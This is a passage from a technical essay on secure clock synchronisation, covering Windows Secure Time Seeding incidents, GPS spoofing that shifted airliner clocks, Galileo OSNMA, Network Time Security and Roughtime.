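Secure Time Seeding is a Windows feature that, like OpenNTPd, estimates the date from encrypted web connections. Microsoft released it in November 2015 and turned it on by default, to correct clocks that were so wrong that devices could no longer connect securely. On some servers, it changed correct clocks by weeks or months.

### The circular dependency

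TLS, formerly called SSL, is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A client that connects over TLS compares the dates in the server's certificate with its own clock. If the clock is badly wrong, a current certificate looks expired or not yet valid, and the client refuses the connection. The client then can't get the correct time over a secure connection, because it needs roughly correct time to check the certificate.

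Microsoft's *Secure Time Seeding* explains why the problem was growing. A desktop PC has a small battery that runs its clock while the power is off. Makers of tablets and thin laptops dropped this battery and used the main one instead, so the clock stops when the main battery goes flat. The device typically restarts with a random date, and its owner sees only that email and websites no longer work.

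The device could ask an ordinary NTP server, which needs no certificate, but then anyone who could alter the reply could choose the date. Microsoft considered running a special time server that clients would contact over TLS while ignoring errors caused by wrong dates. It decided against this partly because any exception to the security checks could expose clients to attack. The server would also always have to be available, and some networks might block it.

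### How Windows estimates the date

Microsoft's design uses connections that the device makes anyway. During the handshake, the exchange of messages that opens a TLS connection, a client can verify the signatures on a certificate without knowing the date, and it checks the certificate's dates towards the end. Even a connection the client then refuses can therefore provide evidence about the time.

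Windows collects two pieces of evidence. One is the server time field, four bytes in which older versions of TLS put the server's clock reading, in seconds since the start of 1970. The other is the validity period of the certificate-status response, a signed statement from the certificate's issuer that the certificate has not been revoked. Some servers attach this statement to the handshake. If it is current, the true time lies between its start and end dates. Microsoft considered this range very reliable, but few servers supplied one. The range could also be as long as a week, which is too wide to set a clock by, though much better than a date several years off.

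Any one server could be wrong, so Windows combines evidence from many connections. It calculates the smallest time range it considers reliable and gives that range a confidence score. If the score is high enough and the clock is grossly wrong, the Windows Time service resets the clock, and NTP then makes the finer correction. Kaspersky's *Wrong system time and insecure Secure Time Seeding* says the reset uses the median of the range, though Microsoft has not published the exact algorithm.

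Suppose a tablet starts up with its clock set to 2010 when the true date is 6 June 2016. Its mail program and browser contact several servers and reject their certificates as not yet valid. Four servers report times on 6 June within a minute of one another, and a fifth reports a date in 2071. One of the four also attaches a signed certificate status response, valid from 3 to 10 June. The four times agree and fall within that period, so Windows can ignore the fifth and set the clock to 6 June. The programs then try again and accept the certificates.

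The feature keeps comparing the clock with its own estimate even after the clock is right, and corrects any large error it finds. Microsoft presented this as a further obstacle to tampering, but it also allows a wrong estimate to replace a correct time.

### A time field filled with random data

The design assumes that the server time field usually holds the correct time. Microsoft wrote that most servers gave a fairly accurate value and the rest gave random ones. But TLS had never required an accurate value. A Tor Project proposal quotes the TLS 1.2 standard: "Clocks are not required to be set correctly by the basic TLS protocol".

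Developers had also begun to remove the time from the field two years before Microsoft released the feature. *Deprecating gmt_unix_time in TLS* (Mathewson and Laurie, 2013) proposed that all versions of the protocol stop sending it. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, began filling the field with random bytes. Mathewson explained in *Do not include a timestamp in the Client/ServerHello Random field* that the time travelled unencrypted and could help an observer recognise the same machine on different networks. The time was supposed to protect against a poor random-number generator, but that protection was doubtful because a machine can easily open two connections in the same second. Mozilla's library made the same change, which briansmith had requested in *libssl stores current time in gmt_unix_time field of ClientHello and ServerHello*. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, has no time field.

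Combining many samples protects against random values only if those values disagree with one another. Four random bytes, read as a time, can give any date from 1970 to 2106. The chance that two such values fall within a day of each other is

2 × 86,400 / 2³² ≈ 1 in 25,000.

A tablet that makes a few dozen connections will almost never see such a match. But n values form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 random values contain about 20 matching pairs on average, and a busy server may collect 1,000 values quickly. How often this would give Windows the wrong time depends on how many samples it compares and what counts as agreement, and Microsoft has published neither.

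Random data also doesn't fully explain the false times. Only about 1.5% of random values fall within a year of the present, yet individual administrators described jumps of weeks or months. Either Windows discards very distant dates, or some of the false times came from machines whose clocks were wrong. Cartwright (2024), a member of Microsoft's Active Directory support team, favours the second explanation in *Secure Time Seeding on DCs*, attributing the wrong times to TLS connections with "woefully misconfigured devices". Microsoft's official guidance, *Secure Time Seeding recommendations for Windows Server*, says only that matching anomalous data from different services might have caused the incidents. It adds that Microsoft has no information about which applications or services are incompatible with the feature.

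### Incidents on servers

In August 2023 the technology news site Ars Technica reported that the clock on a Windows server in a Norwegian data centre had jumped 55 days ahead. The server kept a table of phone numbers that were moving between carriers. Each transfer date worked like a not-before time, so because the clock was ahead, the server listed future transfers as complete and calls went to the wrong carriers.

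A few months later, an administrator reported a similar jump on a domain controller that took its time from Microsoft's public server. According to *time.windows.com wrong time on 5th December 2023* (starman2heven, 2023), the clock moved from 5 December 2023 to 12 May 2024 just before five in the morning and returned about eight minutes later. The same administrator later put the jump at seven minutes and described the result as catastrophic. Kerberos authentication failed, as expected of a system that normally allows five minutes of clock skew. Windows Hello sign-in (by face, fingerprint or PIN) also failed, as did service accounts whose passwords Windows manages automatically. A production database recorded the wrong date in its audit trail.

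The authentication failures were obvious because people could not sign in, and somebody had to investigate. The audit trail was corrupted silently because the database accepted the new entries as normal. Anyone who sorts those entries by time will find several minutes of December's activity, unmarked, among the records for May. Correcting the clock does not repair them. The phone-routing failure also produced no warning on the server, which kept answering queries, but callers noticed when they could not get through.

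Some effects appear only later. Microsoft's *How to configure the Windows Time service against a large time offset* warns that a jump in time can cause computers to change their account passwords early. If the two sides of a relationship then hold different passwords, an administrator may have to reset them by hand.

One precaution against repeated payments is to keep records of used authorizations well past their expiry. A clock that jumps forward and back could also defeat this precaution. If the jump is longer than the extra retention period, the program deletes recent records, and their authorizations become valid again once the clock returns. The program would therefore also have to stop deleting records after a large clock change until someone had confirmed the date.

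An earlier fault in the feature moved clocks backwards. Microsoft's *Windows computer clock resets to a previous date and time* describes computers that were turned off and restarted on a private network with no TLS servers. Windows had no new evidence of the time to collect, so it set the clock from old saved data. This put the clock at least a day behind and overrode any change an administrator had made. Microsoft's original description says a 2016 update fixed this, but the support article still lists Windows 10 and later versions as affected.

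### Why the cause was hard to find

Most of the errors soon corrected themselves, and Microsoft says that in most cases nobody could reproduce them. By the time an administrator looked at the server, its clock was usually right again. Many organisations did not monitor the time, and some discovered the error only while investigating its effects.

The logs were also misleading. Windows records that the clock has changed and which process changed it, but Secure Time Seeding runs inside the Windows Time service, which also applies NTP corrections. Cartwright says only the service's debug log identifies the feature as the cause. An administrator would have to turn that log on before the fault happened, and Cartwright does not recommend running it all the time.

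Nine days after the jump, starman2heven asked whether Microsoft's time server had been wrong, a natural suspicion for an administrator who saw that the Windows Time service had moved the clock. Another user suggested adding more time sources, which was reasonable advice for a bad NTP server but would not have stopped Secure Time Seeding from ignoring all of them. It was only after reading about the Norwegian case that starman2heven identified the feature as the likely cause.

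Reports of clock jumps continued. *Secure Time Seeding (STS) strikes again* (robmacf9108931, 2024) described a domain controller that jumped forward several months, and a reader of Cartwright's article described one that moved six months ahead and then back. Both attributed the jumps to STS based on symptoms rather than debug logs. The strongest evidence against the feature is that disabling it solved some cases of lasting clock errors reported to Microsoft.

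### Microsoft's advice

In *Domain Time Synchronization in the Age of Working from Home*, a post on a Microsoft blog, Madakasira (2020) described the feature as a way to correct very large clock errors on consumer PCs. He said that Microsoft had not intended it to keep time accurately enough for Active Directory, although it was also on by default on computers in a domain. Domain controllers in data centres seldom have flat batteries, so the feature offered them little benefit and could do much more harm.

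In its first public response, in 2023, Microsoft told Ars Technica that the feature worked as intended in default configurations. It attributed the problems to unusual conditions at particular customers and recommended disabling the feature only in those isolated cases. A senior Microsoft support engineer had already told administrators to disable it on all domain controllers, but he labelled this "UNOFFICIAL advice" and his personal opinion. In September 2024 Cartwright reported an increase in cases and urged administrators to decide whether they wanted the feature.

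In April 2025, Microsoft officially recommended that customers disable Secure Time Seeding on domain controllers, virtual machine hosts and any server with time-sensitive work, and consider disabling it on all other Windows servers, even those that have never had a problem. Microsoft still describes the incidents as rare and says the feature has often kept time more reliably than computer hardware over long periods.

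The feature is off by default in Windows Server 2025 but on in Windows Server 2016, 2019 and 2022. It also remains on in the desktop versions of Windows, where Microsoft sees no similar pattern of faults and some devices with old batteries may depend on it. An operator who runs an agent's gateway on one of the older servers therefore has to turn it off. Windows Server 2025 also needs checking. According to Microsoft's *Windows Time service tools and settings*, the Group Policy that sets Windows Time options for many computers still has the feature on by default, and its values override those on each machine. An administrator who enabled the policy to change something else could turn the feature back on.

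### Limits on the size of a correction

Domain controllers already had the 48-hour limit that protected the newer ones in 2012. The Windows Time service accepts a time s from another machine only if

−N ≤ s − c ≤ P,

where c is the computer's own clock reading, P the largest forward correction allowed and N the largest backward one. On stand-alone computers both limits are 15 hours by default, while computers in a domain other than its controllers still have none. The stand-alone figure is hard to reconcile with the tests by Konjerla and colleagues, in which a Windows client eventually accepted an error of one week.

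Secure Time Seeding bypasses the limits, according to Cartwright, which is how it could move a domain controller's clock by five months. The errors it was meant to correct were larger than the limits allow, so it could hardly have worked within them. Administrators who relied on the 48-hour limit had no reason to expect the exception.

The limit could also prevent a wrong clock from being corrected. On 5 December 2023 the domain controller was 159 days ahead, so a correct reply from an NTP server would have differed from its clock by more than the default limit allowed. If that limit was in force, something other than NTP must have corrected the clock, probably Secure Time Seeding itself as new samples arrived. This would also explain why some servers' clocks stayed wrong until someone disabled the feature.

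A controller whose clock is far off therefore stays wrong until someone intervenes. Microsoft accepts this drawback within a domain because the same limit stops one faulty controller from passing the wrong time to the others and gives an administrator time to investigate.

Microsoft chose a limit of 48 hours, rather than five or 15 minutes, so that Windows could still correct ordinary mistakes. It assumed the largest of these would be a daylight-saving fault combined with a wrong date. Error messages caused by a wrong clock, such as "access denied", rarely point to the clock. Microsoft still recommends a limit of an hour or less for stand-alone computers, depending on their time source and security needs.

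An operator can also set separate limits for forward and backward corrections. Backward corrections make expired credentials valid again, so a gateway could allow a smaller correction backward than forward. If the gateway's clock then ran far ahead, the clock would stay ahead and the gateway would refuse valid tokens, which users would notice.

Windows has a separate defence against brief errors. If a time source that has been consistent suddenly differs by five seconds or more, the service normally waits for the difference to last 15 minutes before accepting it. A computer that took its time from the domain controller during those eight minutes should have ignored the false date, even with no limit on the size of corrections. The delay does little harm when the new time is correct, but it doesn't protect against an error that lasts longer than 15 minutes.

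## GPS spoofing that changed aircraft clocks

Many of NTP's top-level (stratum 1) servers get their time from the Global Positioning System (GPS), the US satellite navigation system. So do mobile phone networks, electricity grids, broadcasters and trading venues, all of which need clocks in distant places to agree closely. A GPS receiver is cheap, works without a network connection, and normally keeps time to within a millionth of a second. But the ordinary civilian signal carries no proof of who sent it. Since September 2023, military transmitters have repeatedly given airliners false positions and sometimes false dates.

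### How a receiver gets the time

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and continuously broadcasts its position and the time. The signal takes about 0.07 seconds to reach the ground. A receiver compares the time of sending with the time of arrival to work out how far away the satellite is. Because light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, even a tiny error in the receiver's own clock would spoil the result. The receiver therefore treats that error as a fourth unknown, alongside its three coordinates. For each satellite,

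measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × receiver's clock error).

Four satellites give four equations, which the receiver solves for its position and its clock error together. A receiver fixed to the roof of a data centre has a known position, so it needs only one satellite to get the time.

The equations supply the fine part of the time. The receiver reads the date from the satellite's message, which gives it as a week number and a count of seconds within the week. A false message can therefore contain a date that is wrong by years.

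### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals with radio noise, so the receiver loses them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's *Improving the Operation and Development of Global Positioning System (GPS) Equipment* (2023) distinguishes jamming from accidental interference only by intent, since both have the same effect. A clock that loses GPS keeps running on its own oscillator, and the receiver can report the loss. An oscillator with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by less than a tenth of a second an hour.

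Spoofing replaces the satellites' signals with false ones that look valid. The receiver reports no fault and passes a false position and time to everything connected to it. Receivers check whether the satellites' signals agree, which exposes a single faulty satellite. However, OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) explains that this check cannot detect false signals that all agree. NTP clients had the same problem when all three of their servers gave the same false time.

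OPSGROUP is a membership organisation for people who work in international flight operations, and 950 of them contributed to the report. They found that almost all the spoofing came from military units trying to confuse drones and missiles. They found no evidence that anyone had targeted civil aircraft, so the wrong clocks appear to be a side effect.

Receivers on the ground are easier to protect. They stay in one place, so apparent movement is a sign of false signals, and their owners can connect them to a better oscillator that exposes a sudden time change. But an NTP client gains little from comparing several servers if they all rely on GPS receivers in the same affected area. By contrast, the server that ignored the Naval Observatory's fault in 2012 compared sources based on eight kinds of reference clock.

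### An airliner whose clocks jumped ahead by years

Ken Munro, founder of the British security firm Pen Test Partners, described one case at the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas in August 2024. According to Pearson's Reuters report, *GPS spoofers 'hack time' on commercial airlines, researchers say*, the clocks on an aircraft belonging to "a major Western airline" suddenly jumped forward by years. The aircraft lost its encrypted communications and stayed on the ground for weeks while engineers reset its systems by hand. Munro declined to name the airline or the aircraft.

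Pen Test Partners' *The unexpected effects of GPS spoofing on aviation safety* (2025) describes what appears to be the same incident in more detail. The passenger Wi-Fi was one of the first systems to fail, because it uses digital certificates to protect the link between the aircraft and the ground. Some cabin crew services failed with it. Engineers had to reinstall the software on several onboard systems, which kept the aircraft out of service for two weeks.

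In its explanation, the firm writes that the clock had moved far into the future and that the certificates were therefore "not even valid yet", but that happens when a clock is behind. The aircraft would have refused the connection in either case, so the slip does not undermine the main claim, but it is a reason to treat the technical details with caution. Both accounts also come from Munro's firm, and outsiders cannot check them without knowing the airline.

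Other evidence makes the case plausible. OPSGROUP reports that spoofing has left aircraft stuck on the ground, and that repairs took days or weeks when false data had corrupted a receiver's permanent memory. Some receivers had to go back to their manufacturers.

The repair may have involved a circular dependency like the one between certificates and time on a Windows device. Modern aircraft check digital signatures on the software that engineers install, and need the date to validate the certificates behind those signatures. Engineers may therefore have to correct an aircraft's date before they can install new software. Pen Test Partners does not say whether this happened.

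Munro told Reuters that a false time would not make an aircraft crash, but he was concerned that one minor failure could follow another until something serious happened.

### Clocks that refuse to go back

Pen Test Partners attributes the difficulty of the repair to rollback protection. Many GPS receivers accept forward changes to their time but reject backward ones, because real time never runs backwards. A false signal can therefore set such a receiver's clock to a future time. When the true signal returns, the receiver rejects it as an attempt to set the clock back, so the clock stays wrong.

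The rule has a sound purpose, which is to keep expired credentials from working again unnoticed, even if the result is a more visible failure. That may still be the better choice on an aircraft, where the crew can fall back on voice radio, but the drawback is serious if the clock then stays wrong for two weeks.

These receivers are vulnerable because they don't limit how far their clocks can move forward. Pen Test Partners gives leap seconds as an example of why receivers must accept forward changes, but an added leap second holds a clock back, as it did in the Cloudflare outage. A more likely reason is that receivers switched off for months have to catch up when they restart.

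Amsüss guarded against the same danger by having devices accept the time only from their own authorization server. An ordinary civilian GPS receiver has no comparable way to restrict which signals it accepts.

Not every receiver has rollback protection. Tangel and FitzGerald's *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials* (Wall Street Journal, September 2024) mentions pilots' reports of clocks "resetting to earlier times". OPSGROUP also describes false dates in the past and well into the future. According to AIN's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Events Present Growing Danger* (2024), reported changes ranged from a couple of hours to 12 hours, far less than the jump Munro described. OPSGROUP agrees that forward changes are worse and advises crews to check the date during spoofing, because a forward change is likely to cause more trouble with the receiver afterwards.

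A receiver can also keep false data after its clock has recovered. It stores each satellite's orbital data with a timestamp that works as an expiry time, and replaces the data when that time has passed. If false data has a timestamp several hours ahead, the receiver keeps it instead of the true data. OPSGROUP describes how a receiver could then appear normal when the aircraft leaves the affected area, but start giving wrong positions an hour or more later, as the satellites with false stored data rise above the horizon. The report suggests this may have happened on a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024, whose erratic recorded track fits the explanation but does not prove it.

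The remedy is a full reset that clears the receiver's memory. An ordinary restart may leave the false orbital data in place, and on many aircraft crews can reset the receiver only on the ground. In late 2024, pilots told Pen Test Partners that a new procedure allowed some receivers to recover in flight.

OPSGROUP also recommends that receivers check the time after losing the satellites. A receiver would compare the time in any new signal with the time it had in memory. If the two differed by much, it would reject the signal and raise a warning. This check is easy because a receiver's clock drifts slowly. An oscillator with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by only 0.7 seconds in ten hours, so a jump of an hour after a period of jamming cannot be a correction for drift. The check would reject large jumps in either direction, while rollback protection rejects only backward ones. But engineers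 would still need a way to override the check on a receiver that had already accepted a false date.

### Messages with the wrong time

Pilots and air traffic controllers exchange some instructions as text over a datalink, which takes its timestamps from the aircraft clock. The two datalink systems in use respond differently to a wrong time.

The Aeronautical Telecommunication Network (ATN) compares the aircraft's time with the ground system's. The ground system can reject messages that appear to be too old or from the future. If the aircraft is already connected when its clock changes, it marks new messages from the ground as invalid. The crew finds out only when the ground system ends the connection and the cockpit displays a notice.

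The Future Air Navigation System (FANS) makes no such comparison and works normally with any date. Controllers can turn on a monitor that flags delayed messages. If the aircraft's clock is wrong, the monitor flags messages that were just sent, but the crew can still answer them.

ATN therefore fails closed, after a short period in which the crew may not know that messages are missing. FANS stays available, but without the optional monitor, no time check warns the crew that an instruction is old. Pen Test Partners states that a time difference of more than one second breaks the datalink connection, but this cannot be true of FANS if OPSGROUP's account is correct.

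Losing the datalink is safe in itself because crews can use the radio, but it takes up more of the controllers' attention. European control centres told the workgroup that the loss reduced the number of aircraft they could handle.

Crews on some aircraft can protect the datalink by switching the clock from GPS to its internal oscillator before they enter an affected area. Pen Test Partners thinks relying on pilots to do this gives them too much responsibility. Several airlines have automated part of the work with a ground program that checks the clock times in messages from their aircraft, and they warn the crew if those times suggest spoofing.

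Aircraft check position more carefully than time. *GNSS RFI*, a Boeing presentation (Murphy, 2026), shows that several navigation systems compare the satellite position with other sensors, although nobody has measured how well this works against spoofing. Many functions, including the datalink and software loading, use the time and date "without crosschecking". The presentation also says the industry has given too little thought to how accurate and reliable shared time needs to be.

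### Counts of interference

Published counts of interference vary greatly because they measure different things. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* gives figures from a regional safety report by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. OPSGROUP used researchers' estimates based on the positions aircraft broadcast, and Tangel and FitzGerald drew on the same research group.

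*Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in the aircraft's maintenance system that logs each symptom of interference and where it occurred. By May 2025, the monitor was running on 841 Boeing 777s and 45 Boeing 787s.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO, as given by EconoTimes | January 2023 to September 2024 | Reported events | 25,756 jamming and 10,497 spoofing, together 0.77 per 1,000 flights |
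| OPSGROUP | 15 July to 15 August 2024 | Spoofed flights, estimated from broadcasts | 41,000 |
| Tangel and FitzGerald | August 2024 | Affected flights per day, estimated from broadcasts | More than 1,100 |
| Murphy | June 2024 to May 2025 | Flights on which the monitor logged a GPS problem | 90,532 of 305,510, or 296 per 1,000 |

Boeing's rate is nearly 400 times ICAO's. Boeing's monitor logs every symptom automatically, whereas ICAO's figure depends on someone filing a report. Many of the 777's long-haul routes also cross the eastern Mediterranean, the Black Sea or other affected regions. Neither rate gives the risk for an average flight.

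Both estimates based on broadcasts show a steep rise in spoofing during 2024, but they disagree about its size. OPSGROUP estimates that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January and 1,500 by August. It calls this a 500% increase, though the figures amount to 400%. Tangel and FitzGerald report only a few dozen a day in February, which would make the increase much larger.

Only Boeing's figures show how often clocks were wrong. The other estimates are based on broadcasts that contain an aircraft's position but not its date. The public interference maps also contain position but not date, and *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping* (Barodzka, 2026) says people often misunderstand them.

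Of the flights with symptoms, 72% lost GPS, 19% had position errors and 9% had date or time errors. The date or time errors affected about 8,100 flights, or 2.7% of all those monitored. They were the least common of the three problems but the most persistent. Before landing, aircraft recovered from 94% of GPS losses and 88% of position errors, but only 77% of date or time errors. If the 77% is a share of flights, about 1,900 flights landed with the date or time still wrong.

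Recovery from time errors also varied with the receiver, from 45% for one model on the 777 to 93% for the one on the 787. Murphy warns that these models met different kinds of interference, so the comparison is not a fair test. Differences in rollback protection could explain the range, but Boeing does not give a cause. The figures make Munro's account more credible because they show that wrong dates often outlast the interference, but they don't measure how often a repair takes weeks.

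The figures for 2026 are more local. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a guide for air traffic control organisations, says interference is growing rapidly. In June, BNN's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026) reported hundreds of disruptions in Latvian airspace. On 9 November, suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*). If it was jamming, those aircraft lost their signal rather than receiving a false time.

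### The 2026 audit of US aviation

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report in September 2026 on threats to aircraft communications. The report examined eight systems that depend on radio signals. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had completed formal risk assessments for only one of them, according to *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026).

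GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* adds that the FAA cannot detect interference or spoofing as it happens. Suitable monitoring tools exist, but officials said budget constraints had kept the agency from acquiring them. The FAA therefore investigates only after someone reports a problem. Clock errors that last a few minutes are hard to find this way, as administrators discovered with Secure Time Seeding.

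Investigating late can also leave the cause in dispute. GAO describes the 2022 interference around Dallas as a spoofing attack, but the FAA said in 2024 that it had found no proof the interference was intentional.

GAO also found weak authentication in the text messages between aircraft and the ground, which could let someone send a false message cancelling a clearance. It made nine recommendations, including stronger authentication for these messages, and the Department of Transportation accepted all of them on the FAA's behalf. But stronger authentication could make the datalink depend more on the aircraft clock. If the new design uses certificates or timestamps, an aircraft with the wrong date could lose a FANS connection that would work today. Designers would need to protect the clock too, or use nonces to show that messages are fresh.

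### Galileo's authenticated signal

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, offers Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which lets a receiver verify that navigation data, including the date and time, came from Galileo. The service became operational in July 2025 and is free to anyone whose receiver supports it.

A satellite has little room in its signal for full digital signatures, so OSNMA relies on releasing keys late. The satellite sends its data with a short code calculated from the data and a secret key, then releases the key about 30 seconds later. The receiver stores the data and the code, then uses the key to repeat the calculation. If the result matches the code, whoever created the code had the key before its release. The keys form a chain, so a receiver can check each new key against an earlier one. Galileo signs the start of the chain with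 an ordinary digital signature.

Once Galileo has released a key, anyone can use it to create a valid code. The receiver must therefore be certain that the code arrived before the release, and for that it needs a clock of its own. If its clock reads c when the code arrives, could be wrong by up to E, and the key is due for release at time R, the receiver can trust the code only if

c + E < R.

Since a code arrives about 30 seconds before its key, E has to be less than about 30 seconds. For receivers with poorer clocks, Galileo also sends some codes whose keys arrive about five minutes later than that. A receiver whose clock is further behind than it assumes may accept forged data, and one whose clock is too far ahead rejects genuine data. Similarly, an expiry check may accept something that has expired if its clock is behind, and reject something still valid if its clock is ahead.

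A receiver therefore needs roughly the right time before it can verify the time, and it must get this from a source other than the signal it is checking. An oscillator with an error of 20 parts per million stays within 30 seconds for about 17 days after being set correctly. That would be enough for an aircraft in regular service, but not for equipment that has spent a year in storage with no working clock. The clock must also be independent, but on many aircraft GPS continually updates the main clock, so a false GPS date would corrupt the reference that OSNMA needs.

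Airliners do not yet have receivers that can use the service. Murphy lists OSNMA as part of a new standard for aircraft receivers that use several satellite systems and two frequencies. The standard is expected to be published in early 2027, and manufacturers will then have to certify and install the equipment. The same presentation lists Chimera, a comparable scheme for GPS, as a technology option.

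OSNMA does not protect against jamming. It authenticates the data in a signal but not its arrival time, so it cannot exclude genuine signals that someone has recorded and rebroadcast after a delay. The receiver's own clock limits how long that delay can be. With the ordinary codes, the resulting error stays below about half a minute. An error of that size would disrupt a phone network that needs microsecond accuracy but would hardly affect a token valid for 15 minutes. A jump of several years, as in Munro's account, would fail the check unless the receiver also accepted the date from an unauthenticated GPS signal.

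## Network Time Security and the NIST failures of December 2025

Network Time Security (NTS) lets an NTP client check who sent a time message and whether anyone has altered it, much as OSNMA does for Galileo. The IETF published it as standard RFC 8915 in September 2020. Most devices still use unprotected time, although Ubuntu has installed NTS by default since October 2025. In December 2025, two campuses of NIST, which keeps official US time with the Navy, had faults in their time sources within two weeks. Servers that authenticated their replies kept answering at both campuses.

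### Shared keys and Autokey

NTP already offered authentication with shared keys. The server calculates a short code from the message and the key, and the client repeats the calculation. If the codes match, someone who holds the key wrote the message. According to *Authentication Support*, a page of the NTP software's documentation, both sides must agree on the key, its type and its number in advance, and there are at most 65,535 key numbers. NIST gives each user a separate key. Applicants name up to four fixed network addresses, and the servers answer only those addresses. This may suit a bank, but a laptop that moves between networks can't use it, and an operating system maker could not arrange it for millions of customers.

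Autokey automated key exchange, but it was weak. Salz reports in RFC 9748 that documentation errors in the original Autokey software also left many entries in the official registry of NTP fields with digits in the wrong order.

Digital signatures would remove the need for shared secrets, because anyone can check a signature with the signer's public key. But public-key operations are generally orders of magnitude slower than shared-key ones, as Franke, Sibold and colleagues explain in *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol* (2020), so a server that signed every reply would be easy to overload. NTS uses public-key cryptography once, to agree on keys, and shared keys after that.

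### How NTS works

The client first opens a TLS connection to a key-establishment server and checks its certificate, as a browser would. The client and server choose an encryption method. The server then sends the client a supply of cookies and, if the time server is a different machine, that machine's address. Both sides derive the same two keys from the TLS connection's secrets, one for requests and one for replies. The connection closes after one exchange, and the server keeps no record of the client.

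A public time server may have too many clients to store keys for each, so the client stores them for the server in cookies. In the RFC's suggested format, a cookie contains the client's two keys and the chosen encryption method, encrypted with a master key that only the servers hold. The client can't read the cookie, and the server can detect any change to it. When the client sends the cookie back with a request, the time server decrypts it and uses its contents to check the request and protect the reply.

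To ask for the time, the client sends an ordinary NTP message with three additions: a random identifier of at least 32 bytes, one cookie, and an authentication code that covers the rest. The server recovers the keys from the cookie, checks the code and fills in its timestamps. Its reply repeats the identifier and includes a new cookie in encrypted form, along with an authentication code calculated with the other key. The client normally uses each cookie only once, so that an eavesdropper can't use cookies to recognise the same device on two networks. The timestamps are sent unencrypted because the time is not secret.

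The client accepts a reply only if the code is correct and the identifier, a nonce, matches an unanswered request. An old reply has a valid code, but its identifier no longer matches, so an attacker can't freeze the client's clock by replaying old messages. Malhotra and Goldberg showed that this attack was possible in NTP's broadcast mode. Plain NTP uses the client's own timestamp as the identifier, but it is only 64 bits long and some clients make most of it predictable. The server needs no replay protection because answering the same request twice does no harm.

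NTS also improves on the 2015 repairs to NTP's rate-limiting messages. Once a server has sent an authentic reply, the client ignores any rate-limiting or error message from it that lacks the identifier of a current request. An attacker elsewhere on the internet can't guess the identifier, but one on the route between client and server can read it and forge such a message, because these messages have no authentication code.

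NTS applies only to the mode in which a client sends a request and a server replies. Franke and colleagues still recommend shared keys for broadcast and the other modes.

### Delayed and blocked messages

Someone on the route who can't alter a message can still delay it. A delayed reply has a correct code and a current identifier, so the client accepts it. As with accidental differences in delay, the resulting error can't exceed half the round trip. With a round trip of 200 ms, uneven delay can shift the offset by at most 100 ms, and reaching that limit would require one of the messages to arrive instantly.

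An attacker can lengthen the round trip, but a client stops using a server if the total delay back to the reference clock exceeds a limit. The standard limit is one second, which caps the error at half a second, although some software allows more. Repeating the attack doesn't add to the error, because each exchange makes a new comparison between the client's clock and the server's. Delaying messages therefore cannot make a token that expired a minute ago valid again. Cryptography offers no practical remedy for delay attacks, so Franke and colleagues suggest using several servers, or several network routes to one server.

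The attacker can also block the key exchange. If a client responded by returning to plain NTP, it would fail open, and the attacker could forge the time as before. Under the RFC, developers are not to allow this unless the user explicitly asks for it. A client that follows the rule runs on its own oscillator while the exchange is blocked. With an oscillator error of 20 parts per million, its clock would drift by less than a minute in a month, so a machine that recently had the right time loses little by refusing plain NTP.

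### The first connection

A machine that starts with the wrong date must check the dates in the server's certificate against a clock it has not yet set. Microsoft tried to escape this circular dependency with Secure Time Seeding. Franke and colleagues concede that there is no perfect solution and that a client may sometimes have to accept a certificate that looks expired or not yet valid. The danger is limited because an expired certificate is useful only to an attacker who also has its private key.

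They suggest several ways to reduce the risk. The client can save the time to permanent storage at intervals and reject any certificate that expired before the last saved time. Amsüss proposed the same kind of lower bound for devices without a trusted clock. The client can also compare several servers, so that an attacker needs more than one stolen key.

Another suggestion is to check that the first time replies after a key exchange fall within the certificate's validity period. This check can also catch an honest server's mistakes. If the Naval Observatory's servers had used NTS in 2012, they would have sent the year 2000 with valid codes. A client that made this check after a new key exchange would have rejected the date, because the certificate did not exist in 2000. But a client using cookies from the previous week might not have repeated the check, and the check would not have caught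 an error of an hour.

Ubuntu runs a separate time server for machines that have no hardware clock or start with a very large time error. Ubuntu's *Synchronize time using chrony* explains that the operating system includes this server's certificate, which Ubuntu issued privately instead of using a public certificate authority. Ubuntu presumably did this because a private issuer can make a certificate valid for much longer than the 200 days now allowed for public ones, but a thief who stole the server's key could then use it for longer.

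### Roughtime and Khronos

Roughtime is a separate protocol for clients without even an approximate date. It aims to provide approximate time securely and to give clients a standard format for reporting servers that contradict one another (Ladd and Dansarie, *Roughtime*, 2026).

The client's software includes each server's long-term public key, so the client can identify the server without checking a certificate's dates. The client sends a nonce, and the server signs a reply that contains the nonce, a time m and a margin r. By signing, the server commits to the true time being between m − r and m + r.

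The client then asks a second server, using a nonce that it calculates from the first reply. Since nobody could have known that nonce earlier, the second signature proves that the second reply came after the first. If both servers are honest, then

m₁ − r₁ ≤ m₂ + r₂.

Suppose server A reports 12:00:00 with a margin of five seconds, and server B, queried next, reports 11:00:00 with the same margin. The inequality fails, so at least one server is wrong, and the client can query more servers for evidence of which. If B were an hour fast instead, the two replies would satisfy the inequality, but the client could expose the error by querying A again. In both cases, the client can publish the signed replies for anyone to verify.

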